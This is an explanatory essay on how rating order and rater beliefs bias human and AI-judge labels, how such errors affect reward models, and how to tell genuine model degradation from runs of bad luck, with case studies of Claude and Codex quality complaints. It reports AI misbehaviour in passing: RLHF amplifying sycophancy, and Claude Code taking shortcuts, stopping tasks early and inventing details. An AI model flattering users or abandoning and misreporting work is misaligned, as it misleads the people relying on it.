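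The event sheets had ten items, so this filter could have produced part of the −0.511 if many workers strongly favored one label. On the sentence sheets, which had twenty items, the 80% worker would produce only −0.02. The results were similar (−0.169 and −0.567) when the researchers instead kept workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time. The filter therefore probably explains little, particularly since the researchers controlled for how often each worker used each label.

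For translations, the researchers standardised each worker's scores by subtracting the worker's mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This makes the scores sum to zero, so a high score forces the others to be slightly lower on average. With 100 independent scores, this produces an autocorrelation of about −0.01. Standardising therefore can't have created the positive coefficients and may have made the effect look slightly smaller.

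Drift is a more serious concern. Standardising removes the effect of a worker's overall generosity, but a worker who is generous for twenty sentences and strict for the next twenty will still show positive autocorrelation, even if no score affects the next. Rejected workers may have drifted more.

Mathur and colleagues divided the translations into three groups by the score of the preceding one. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored on average 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12. These gaps are hard to interpret because all workers saw each sheet in the same order.

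With a coefficient of 0.030, the gap should be only about 0.07, not 0.18, because the top and bottom thirds of a bell-shaped distribution lie about 2.2 standard deviations apart on average. The 0.18 may be too high, because the twelve sheets contained only about 1,200 pairs of neighbors and good translations may have happened to follow good ones. Or the 0.030 may be too low, because the order may have affected every worker's score and therefore the average that served as the gold standard. Giving each worker a different random order would have settled this.

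### Longer runs and tired annotators

Fatigue can also make successive labels alike, because repeating a label takes the least effort. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 tweets to 1.7–1.9, most clearly for two of the students. Agreement among the three fell sharply over the same period. The researchers call this "autopilot" labelling.

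Whether these runs are too long depends on how often each label occurs. In the finished dataset, about 15% of the tweets are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. Independent labels in these proportions would repeat 38% of the time, giving an average run of 1/(1 − 0.38), or about 1.6. The early runs were a little shorter than chance would produce, and the later ones were longer. But the longer runs could come from students beginning to use "neutral" more often rather than from autopilot. Shuffling each student's labels within each batch, as in the test for streaks in a log of AI outputs, would distinguish the two explanations.

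The effort a rating takes can affect it even when the rater isn't tired. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked numbers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. They accepted more wrong numbers when correcting an error took extra work. A log of such decisions would contain long runs of "accept" that have nothing to do with beliefs about chance. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by the same group among the evidence that the order of presentation affects annotators' work.

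Some annotators notice that order affects their ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), annotators scored 1,000 texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One said in an interview that after several subjective texts in a row they might have begun looking for signs of objectivity, and so rated the next texts as more objective. Looking for a change sounds like the gambler's fallacy, but the annotator might equally have been comparing each text with the last few. The annotator was also guessing, months after rating the texts.

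### Ratings of language-model answers

No study appears to have measured how a person's rating of one language-model answer affects their rating of the next. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports a related effect between questions about the same answer, in which people who first check the answer for particular errors give those errors more weight in their overall score.

Language models now do much of the rating, and there is direct evidence that one of their ratings affects the next. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026), three models accepted or rejected 30 research proposals, one after another within a single prompt, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. The other two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, showed similar patterns.

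Part of this gap comes from the design. Each proposal appeared once per batch, so accepting a good one left a slightly weaker set. This could account for at most 1/29, or 3.4 of the 6.4 points. But Li and Ding also fitted a model with a separate quality term for each proposal, and the effect of the previous rating remained negative for all three judges. So ratings can show reversals without human boredom or a human sense of fairness. This is not evidence that human raters do the same with language-model answers.

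### What each cause predicts

The four explanations differ in what they predict, although two of them often produce the same ratings.

| Cause | Rating after a good answer | What matters most | Change during a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | Lower | Number of good answers in a row | None expected |
| Contrast | Lower | How good the last answer was | None expected |
| Assimilation | Higher | The score the rater just gave | May fade as the rater settles on a scale |
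| Fatigue | Same label as before, whatever the quality | Time since the last break | Grows |

The translation data fit assimilation better than fatigue. Among good workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a sheet to 0.015 in the last, but there was no similar decline among rejected workers.

Raters may also learn from a run of one model's answers, as in the dose example, which also makes successive ratings alike. Several causes can operate at once and cancel out, so an autocorrelation of zero would not show that ratings are independent.

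### Testing preference data

The gambler's fallacy is easy to test for when raters choose between two answers. If the software randomly decides which answer appears on the left, the better answer has a 50% chance of being there, regardless of earlier pairs. A rater who has picked the left answer four times in a row may feel that the right-hand answer is due and choose it when the two are close. Contrast does not readily explain this switching, because a very good answer in the last pair should make both new answers look worse. Assimilation and fatigue would make the rater stay on the same side.

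The left-right positions also have a known rate of 50%, and people showed a clear gambler's fallacy under that condition with Rao and Hastie's bingo cage. Some raters always lean towards one side, so an analyst should compare each rater's choices with shuffled copies of the same choices. This test requires the order of the comparisons, the positions of the answers and a label for each rater. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that available preference data often have timestamps but not reliable rater identities, and usually don't record what the rater saw before.

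The test covers only beliefs about sides. Testing whether a run of good answers affects the rating of the next one would require an experiment in which people rate single answers. Researchers could choose target answers of borderline quality and randomly vary the three answers before each target. Beck and colleagues similarly made the first three of ten AI suggestions either all right or all wrong. To prevent raters from learning about one model, researchers running the new experiment could truthfully tell them that the answers come from many models and that half are right.

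An experiment could separate the gambler's fallacy from contrast effects by varying the three answers raters see before a target answer. Some raters would see three excellent answers, others three that barely pass, and others three that fail. The gambler's fallacy should lower the target's ratings equally after the excellent and barely passing answers, provided raters are equally sure that both sets pass. A contrast effect should lower them more after the excellent answers.

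Further groups would separate the causes more directly:

- Some raters learn only that the last three answers were right, without reading them. They have nothing to compare the target with, so a lower rating would point to the gambler's fallacy.
- Others read the three answers but don't rate them. Contrast can still affect these raters, but they have no previous score of their own to stay close to.
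- A random half of the raters say, before each answer appears, how likely it is to be good. Only the gambler's fallacy predicts that this figure will fall after a run of good answers. The other half don't answer this question, because it might itself make people think about streaks.
- Some raters get breaks at random times. If fatigue is the cause, runs of identical labels should become shorter after a break.

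Li and Ding recommend ordering the remaining items by a Williams design, in which every item appears equally often in each position and equally often directly after each other item. With four items, the orders are ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each of the twelve pairs of neighbors, such as A followed by B, occurs once.

A single changed label is almost no evidence that the order of items affected a rating, because raters sometimes label the same item differently when they see it again. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, two annotators labelled 80 sentences twice without being told. One gave the same label both times for 61 sentences, and the other for 67. Choices between answers may be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons of AI responses after three days and preferred the same response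 in 68% of 75 cases.

In a streak, one rating can also affect another two places later by affecting the rating in between. If neighboring ratings have a correlation of −0.2 and nothing else links the ratings, those two places apart will have a correlation of +0.04. To test whether the second-last answer directly affects the current rating, an analyst must therefore control for the last rating. *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness* (2026) corrects for this indirect effect in experiments on vision.

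Such an experiment would need many ratings. If about half of the target answers pass, detecting a difference of d between two groups with 80% power takes about 3.92/d² independent ratings per group. That is about 1,570 ratings per group for a difference of 5 percentage points, and about 17,400 for the umpires' difference of 1.5 points.

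## What order-dependent ratings do to a reward model

If raters let one choice influence the next, some preference labels will be wrong. Their effect on a reward model depends less on how many there are than on whether they favor a particular kind of answer. If they don't, the errors mostly cancel out, even when every rater is influenced in the same way.

### A worked example

Let d be the true difference in reward between the left and right answers, so that an unbiased rater picks the left one with probability σ(d), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Now assume that the rater leans away from the side of the last choice. The log-odds of choosing left, which would otherwise equal d, become

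d − 0.25 if the last choice was left

d + 0.25 if the last choice was right

The figure of 0.25 is about the size of the largest reversal that Mathur and colleagues found among crowd workers, though not in a task with AI outputs. It gives these chances of choosing the left answer:

| True difference d | No bias | Last choice left | Last choice right | Average of the two | Difference learned from the average |
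|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 48.8% | 61.1% | 54.9% | 0.197 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 67.9% | 77.7% | 72.8% | 0.986 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 85.2% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 1.976 |

If the software shuffles the pairs and places the answers at random, the rater's previous choice is equally likely to have been left or right, whatever the current pair is. For d = 1, raters then choose the better answer 72.8% of the time instead of 73.1%. A reward model that fits this rate learns a difference of 0.986 instead of 1. The other differences shrink by a similar percentage, so the ranking of the answers stays the same. They shrink because σ flattens as d grows, so adding 0.25 raises the rate slightly less than subtracting 0.25 lowers it. Halving the bias would reduce the shrinkage to about a quarter of its size.

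The result is different if all raters see the same pairs in the same order, with the same answers on the left. If the previous pair had an obvious winner on the left, nearly everyone has just chosen left, and only 67.9% choose the better answer in the current pair. If the obvious winner was on the right, 77.7% do. Adding raters doesn't remove this gap of almost ten points. In a close pair (d = 0.2), the better answer gets only 48.8% of the votes after an obvious winner on the left, so adding raters makes the worse answer more likely to win.

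The gap is smaller if raters disagreed about the previous pair. If they split 73% to 27%, the gap for d = 1 falls from 9.8 to 4.5 points. If the software chooses the sides separately for each rater, a habit of switching sides cancels out even when everyone sees the pairs in the same order, because the better answer is on the left for only half of the raters.

### Errors that follow content

Even a fixed order with fixed sides need not mislead a reward model much, because the model learns from thousands of pairs which features of answers people prefer, such as accuracy or length. If the order is unrelated to these features, errors in different pairs will tend to cancel out. Errors that repeatedly favor the same feature are more serious.

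*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) states this condition mathematically. It considers all comparisons in which only one of the two answers has some feature, and averages the log-odds that raters prefer that answer. If Bradley–Terry describes the choices correctly, the reward model gives answers with the feature a higher average reward exactly when this average is above zero. The result assumes unlimited data, so collecting more labels doesn't remove this kind of bias.

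Shapira and colleagues applied the condition to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with a user's mistaken belief. For each of many prompts containing such a belief, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers got a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they used a reward model to pick the best of several answers to these prompts, drawing more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic. On the other prompts, drawing more answers made sycophancy less likely.

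Order effects could satisfy the same condition in several ways. One is a fixed batch in which one kind of answer regularly follows another. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could raise a translation system's score by always showing its output right after a good translation. The same thing could happen by accident, for example if a template always puts an easy check question before a difficult medical one.

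Grouping one model's outputs together is another way. Suppose a rater passes or fails single answers, and that the log-odds of a pass fall by 0.25 after a pass and rise by 0.25 after a failure. If q is the log-odds that an unbiased rater would pass an answer, the share of passes in a long series from one model, π, satisfies

π = π × σ(q − 0.25) + (1 − π) × σ(q + 0.25)

When a rater sees answers grouped by model, a model that should have an 80% pass rate gets 77.5%, while one that should have 50% still gets 50%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 27.5. If the two models' answers are randomly mixed instead, the rates are 78.6% and 48.3%, both slightly too low, but the gap remains about 30 points. Assimilation would instead exaggerate the gap between grouped models.

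A run of similar prompts can distort ratings even if the software randomises the sides. A rater might see twenty requests for advice, each with a detailed answer and a brief one, where the detailed answer is better by d = 1. After preferring the detailed answer four times, the rater may feel that a brief one is due. If the rater leans away from the kind of answer they last chose, again by 0.25, the formula above with q = 1 predicts that they will choose the detailed answer 70.8% of the time. The reward model then learns a difference of 0.885, a loss of more than 11%, compared with about 1% when the rater reacts to sides. This switching weakens the preference for detail but can't reverse it, because the rater still picks the detailed answer more than half the time.

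Such runs are likely to occur in real data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 2,500 comparisons from a training set for reward models. When only one answer had lists or similar formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues also edited answers to exaggerate five features, including length and jargon. People slightly disliked the exaggerated features on average (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model favored them (+0.36). Reward models can therefore rely on a feature more than people's preferences justify. This might also happen with a feature that order effects had helped or harmed, though the paper did not study order.

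Finally, individual scores are riskier to use than averages. Mathur and colleagues expect each translation system's average score to be unbiased if the systems appear in random order and there are enough sentences. But the score of an individual translation still depends on what came before it, which is a problem for anyone training an automatic metric on these scores. A reward model also trains on individual labels. It pools what it learns from similar answers, so a wrong label does the most harm on rare topics, where there are few other labels to offset it.

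### A shared belief and a shared error

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk support their hypothesis about annotator strain with a useful argument about errors that many raters share. If strain affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the probability of a certain choice on those labels by δ, the overall probability of that choice changes by f × δ. For example, if strain affects 20% of labels and shifts the probability by 15 percentage points, the overall probability shifts by 3 points, whether there are a hundred raters or a million. This happens even if the raters never influence one another.

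Correlation between raters also means that their labels contain less information than their number suggests. If raters work in groups of n and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate language models.

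Strain might push many raters towards the same kind of answer. The gambler's fallacy instead pushes raters away from whatever they have just seen, which differs between raters unless they see the outputs in the same order. A thousand raters who all believe that runs must end can therefore make unrelated errors. If they work through the same batch, or through batches with similar runs, their errors are correlated and behave like the shift of f × δ.

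No published study appears to show that raters' mistaken beliefs about chance have changed a deployed model. The calculations here show how large the effect would be under the stated assumptions.

### How unstable preference data are already

Order is at most one of many reasons ratings change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. People rated AI answers in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. The researchers paired similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

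| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Rate for the median annotator |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (35.7%) | 36.7% |

These rates depend heavily on which pairs are selected. A language model measured how similar the texts were, and the researchers required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM but only 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other, so a rater who gave those prompts different scores may have been right. For the three pairs that differed only in wording, 29% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart. One person scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

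In one PRISM exchange, the user writes "Hello" and the AI offers to help. One annotator scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is one of 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange more than once. They show that people sometimes change their scores drastically for identical text, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because the researchers drew them from pairs they had already found to be inconsistent.

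Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the errors may not be balanced. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Leaving out the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A ceiling effect might explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look very consistent. The researchers leave open whether removing the highly inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model, and we can't tell from their data how much of the instability came from order.

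### Choices that people don't remember

Some raters don't notice when an answer they rejected is presented as their choice. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the comparisons, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked the participant to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's choice. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 people missed all four.

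Raters may still have remembered what they preferred. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification matched the answer they had chosen. In 42 it matched the swapped one, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. The page also made swaps hard to spot, because it showed one answer without its original position or the alternative. The 91% suggests that many preferences between unfamiliar texts are weak, and a previous choice can sway weak preferences most easily. It doesn't mean that 91% of labels are unreliable, because ordinary rating tasks don't swap answers and seldom ask for written reasons.

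Wu simulated wrong labels by flipping some of the 160,800 comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset, then trained two small reward models on the data. Wrong labels reduced the average margin between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers. Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved this margin for the smaller model, and flipping 32.6% halved it for the larger one. The share of pairs that a model ranks correctly, which is the usual test, barely changed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%.

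By comparison, the bias of 0.25 in the worked example would change at most about 6% of labels. A smaller margin is also not always harmful, because a reward model should be less confident when its labels are less reliable. Wu's test of using reward models to select answers is more informative. With clean labels, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers gave clearly better answers than choosing at random. The benefit declined as Wu flipped more labels and vanished at 50%, because labels flipped half the time contain no information. Yet even the model trained with 50% of labels flipped gave the chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

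The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. In Wu's experiment, flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Order effects are also strongest for close pairs. But Wu flipped every label in the chosen group, whereas a bias of 0.25 would change only about one in sixteen labels even for two equally good answers. The experiment therefore gives reason to worry about order effects on close pairs, but it doesn't estimate their impact.

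Large errors can remain in preference data for a long time. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, went unnoticed for months after the dataset's release. Correcting the scores changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Can training absorb the errors?

Developers already know that labels are noisy, and they have a good reply to most of these concerns. Large datasets average out much of the noise, and better statistical models can correct some of the rest. Experiments support this when the errors are random. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), about a third of 300,000 labels differed from what a noiseless rater would have chosen. The results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though less tightly, and the researchers suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. In *Beyond Binary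 Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random label noise scored 0.804 on a standard test, close to its result without added noise. It scored 0.757 with 50% noise and 0.532, which is near chance, with entirely random labels.

Training methods can compensate for random errors even when no one has identified the wrong labels. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) modified DPO, a method that trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Their version gives less weight to labels that strongly conflict with the partly trained model's predictions. They flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels at random, trained models with both methods, and used a reward model to compare the results with ordinary DPO on unflipped labels. Ordinary DPO on flipped labels won 45.9% of the comparisons when 10% were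 flipped and 34.5% when 30% were. The weighted version won between 53.4% and 55.1%, so it did better with flipped labels than ordinary DPO did without them.

The correction helps much less when errors depend on the content of the responses. In simulations where the true preferences were known, Luo and colleagues tied the flipped labels to a feature unrelated to quality. Ordinary DPO learned preferences that pointed about 34 degrees away from the true direction, and the correction reduced this only to 32 degrees. With the right labels, the error was about 9 degrees. The method starts with an ordinary fit and treats labels that contradict it as suspect. If the errors have already skewed that fit, some of the labels treated as suspect will be correct.

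There is also a limit to what any method can discover from one label per pair. Luo and colleagues prove that, even for someone who knows the true difference d and thinks a reversed label as likely as a normal one, the chance of misjudging which it is can't be lower than

1/(1 + exp(|d|))

This is about 5% for d = 3, 27% for d = 1, and 45% for d = 0.2, which is hardly better than guessing. A method of this kind can therefore find careless mistakes on obvious pairs, but not the small shifts that order effects would produce on close pairs.

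A method for handling noisy labels can even do harm if it assumes the wrong kind of error. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, flipped labels in a way that favored shorter answers. When they flipped at least 20% of the labels, one such method did worse than ordinary DPO. Their own method, which gives less weight to preferences that a small change in the model would weaken sharply, held up better. So some methods can handle errors that depend on content, but a method that works on random flips may fail on them.

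Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the same reply and accept that richer models could represent many kinds of inconsistency. But they object that some answers contain no information about what people value, so adding parameters would not help a model learn values from them. This objection is fair when someone scores a greeting at random. It applies less to order effects, because the rater usually has a preference and the previous choice only shifts it.

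For order effects, then, the reply holds in two situations. If the errors are unrelated to content, a large sample will take care of them. If they are related to content but the developer has recorded the order, the training formula can include it:

log-odds of choosing left = r(left) − r(right) + γ × s

Here s is 1 if the rater's last choice was left and −1 if it was right, and training estimates γ along with the rewards. In the worked example, training would estimate γ at about −0.25 and the reward difference at 1, even if everyone had seen the pairs in the same order, as long as similar pairs followed both left and right choices often enough. But the extra term corrects only for the side of the last choice. If raters instead react to a run of detailed answers, the developer has to anticipate this and add another term.

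## Telling a changed model from a run of bad luck

After several poor answers, users often conclude that the company has made the model worse. An unchanged model frequently produces such runs by chance, but companies also change their products, sometimes by accident. In 2025 and 2026, many users of Anthropic's Claude complained that it had become worse, and they were partly right.

### Three bugs in August 2025

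Complaints that a model has gotten worse often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Willison was responding to Anthropic's admission that a faulty upgrade had degraded one model for 56.5 hours. The company described the whole episode in September 2025 in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first bug appeared on August 5 and sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for very long inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there.

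The second bug put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious errors into code. The third sometimes made the software discard the most probable token before the random draw. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, which also happens without a bug. These two bugs began in late August, and Anthropic did not say what share of requests they affected.

Anthropic found the early reports "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's traffic change.

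Most of the failures that users saw in early August were probably bad luck. Suppose a model normally fails 30% of the time, and every misrouted request fails. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the failure rate rises only to 30.6%, so the bug causes less than 2% of all failures. Even in the worst hour, it would have caused only about 27% of failures. Many users who blamed a fault for their bad answers were therefore mistaken, although a fault did exist.

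### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code forgot things, took shortcuts and abandoned tasks. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, denied that Anthropic had secretly weakened it, according to VentureBeat. He said that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, because users had complained that it used too many tokens. The company had announced the change in its list of updates and in a pop-up. But its early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*.

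On April 23, Anthropic acknowledged in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that three changes had made the tool worse.

| Dates | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| March 26 to April 10 | After an idle hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
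| April 16 to April 20 | New standing instructions limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic had tested the new instructions internally for weeks and found nothing wrong. During the investigation, it ran a wider set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

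The API, which other software uses to access the models directly, was unaffected. Users were right that Claude Code had become worse, but the evidence doesn't support the popular theory that Anthropic had secretly replaced or weakened the model. Many also suspected that the company was short of computing power. Anthropic said it had lowered the effort setting to reduce long delays, but outsiders can't check its motives.

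### What one user's logs showed

The most detailed evidence was an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, posted on April 2 by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the same analysis and includes a note that Claude wrote it from benvanik's own data. Between early February and mid-March, the number of files Claude read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

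Boris Cherny, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, disputed the analysis's main conclusion, which linked the decline to a setting that removed Claude's reasoning from the logs. He said the setting only hid the reasoning and did not reduce it. That is a fair objection for March, but the logs still contained all the reasoning until March 4, and its estimated length had already fallen by 67% in late February. Cherny suggested that this earlier drop was caused by a February 9 change that let the model decide how long to reason.

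Other parts of the analysis are weaker. A script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. But benvanik had added each phrase after Claude had tried to stop too early, so the list was bound to match the later period better. The workload had also grown, from one to three sessions at once in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March.

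InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says that the symptoms in the logs closely match the three causes that Anthropic confirmed. The timing matches less well. Claude read 21.8 files per edit in the week of January 26, 6.3 the following week and 2.8 in the week of February 16. Most of the drop came before March 4, and the largest part came even before the February 9 change. Differences in the work Claude was doing may explain much of the drop.

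Cherny later found signs of a further problem in five transcripts from another user, and reported that Claude had invented details on turns where it did no reasoning but had been correct on turns where it reasoned at length. Cherny suspected that the model was reasoning too little on some turns, and suggested a setting to prevent this. The user tried it and still got poor results. The user had sent the transcripts because they went badly, so they can help engineers find a fault but can't show how common it is.

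### Complaints about OpenAI's models

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its programming tool Codex in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported no conclusive evidence of a large fault, but it did report several small ones. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that could make answers switch languages affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

The investigation missed at least one real fault. On October 1, OpenAI released a version of Codex that deleted certain settings before running other programs, so some of them could no longer find the fast mathematical libraries they needed. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes how its author, johnzfitch, traced the problem in January 2026. One calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI had compared Codex versions from before and after the fault and found no decline, perhaps because the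 fault affected only computers set up in particular ways.

More recent cases are harder to judge. In May 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users and applied a remedy about eight hours later, according to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). On October 27, it opened another investigation, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). On OpenAI's forum, participants in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* said that technical data sent with the answers they received listed a smaller model than the one they had selected. If so, that label is much better evidence of a changed model than a run of failures.

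In September 2026, users of GPT-6 Astra also suspected that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, pointed them to a web page that tries to identify the model from the "random" numbers it produces. Each model, like each person, has its own patterns when making up random sequences. The article also describes an app update that users said had helped somewhat, but it does not confirm that requests had gone to weaker models.

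### How much a few failures should count

Suppose a user knows that a model used to get 70% of answers right and thinks there is a 1% chance that its success rate has fallen to 50%. The odds of a change are then 1 to 99. A failure has a probability of 50% if the model has changed and 30% if it hasn't, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. Each success multiplies them by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. After f failures and s successes in separate conversations, the odds are

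(1/99) × (5/3)ᶠ × (5/7)ˢ

Three failures in a row multiply the odds by 4.63, which raises the probability of a change from 1% to about 4.5%. Someone who pictures ten-ball urns, as in Rabin's model, would multiply the odds by 10 and reach 9%.

A mixed record takes only a little more work. Suppose the next ten answers are

F F S F F F S F S F

This exact sequence has a probability of 0.5¹⁰ = 0.000977 at a 50% success rate and 0.3⁷ × 0.7³ = 0.000075 at 70%, so it is about 13 times as likely at 50%. The odds of a change are now 13 to 99, a probability of 11.6%.

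An unchanged model gets seven or more out of ten answers wrong only about 1% of the time, but this model is still about 88% likely to be the same, because the user had good reason to think a change unlikely. Many people would instead take this record as near proof of a change.

Even odds require nine failures in a row, or more if there are any successes. Each success cancels about 0.66 of a failure, so the condition is roughly

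f = 9 + 0.66 × s

For example, 15 failures and 9 successes bring the probability that the model has changed to 51%. A model whose success rate has fallen to 50% will usually produce failures and successes in about equal numbers, so it takes about 53 answers to reach even odds that it has changed.

This calculation works only if the user decides in advance which answers to count. Suppose the user instead notices three straight failures somewhere in 50 answers. The chance of such a run is 62% for an unchanged model and 98% for a model that fails half the time. The run then multiplies the odds of a change by about 1.6 instead of 4.63, which raises the probability of a change from 1% to 1.6%.

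The starting estimate matters just as much. A user who knows about a recent update and puts the chance of a decline at 10% should raise it to 34% after three failures. On most days between March 4 and April 20, 2026, at least one of the three changes was affecting some Claude Code users, so a starting estimate of 1% would have been too low for them.

But a fall from 70% to 50% is much larger than anything Anthropic measured. If the 3% drop it measured meant a fall from 70% to 67%, each failure would multiply the odds that the model had changed by only 1.1, and it would take 49 failures in a row to reach even odds. No user could notice such a change from their own successes and failures, although a specific symptom might reveal it.

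### What many complaints add

If 100,000 people use an unchanged model that succeeds on 70% of tries, about 2,700 of them will see their next three tries all fail. If 1% of those 2,700 complain, the company gets 27 complaints. Each complaint may be honest and accurate, but people reading them don't hear from the other 97,300 users, who had at least one success.

A sudden rise in complaints is good evidence that something has changed, even though none of the people complaining has strong evidence of it. If complaints average 27 per period and users complain independently, chance alone would produce 50 or more in only about one period in 20,000. If the success rate fell to 50%, about 12,500 users would see three failures in a row and 125 would complain.

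People may have become more willing to complain. If news of a decline spreads and 4.6% of the users with three failures complain instead of 1%, there will also be about 125 complaints even if the model hasn't changed. Laurenzo's analysis, which spread widely in April 2026, probably encouraged other users to report their own bad sessions. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions habituation as another explanation. As users get used to a model that once amazed them, they notice its flaws more.

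A real fault that affects few people can also go unnoticed in the complaints. Suppose 800 of the 100,000 users are stuck on faulty servers where the success rate is 50%. They have a much worse product, and about 100 of them will see three failures in a row, instead of about 22. But the total across all users rises only from 2,700 to about 2,780. If 1% of those people complain, the company will receive less than one extra complaint on average, so it will see nothing unusual.

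Specific complaints are more useful than general ones. A working model fails at hard tasks every day, but it almost never puts Thai characters into an English answer for no reason, so a few independent reports of this symptom are better evidence of a fault than hundreds of reports that the model seems stupid. In 2025, OpenAI made reports more informative by letting engineers trace each one to the hardware that had produced the answer. If reports cluster on one group of machines, a general change in users' mood can't easily explain the cluster.

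### Running the same prompts again

Users or companies can test whether a model has changed by running a fixed set of prompts on a schedule. They choose the prompts and times in advance, so a run of bad luck can't influence which outputs they count. Since the prompts stay the same, a run of hard questions can't be mistaken for a decline in the model.

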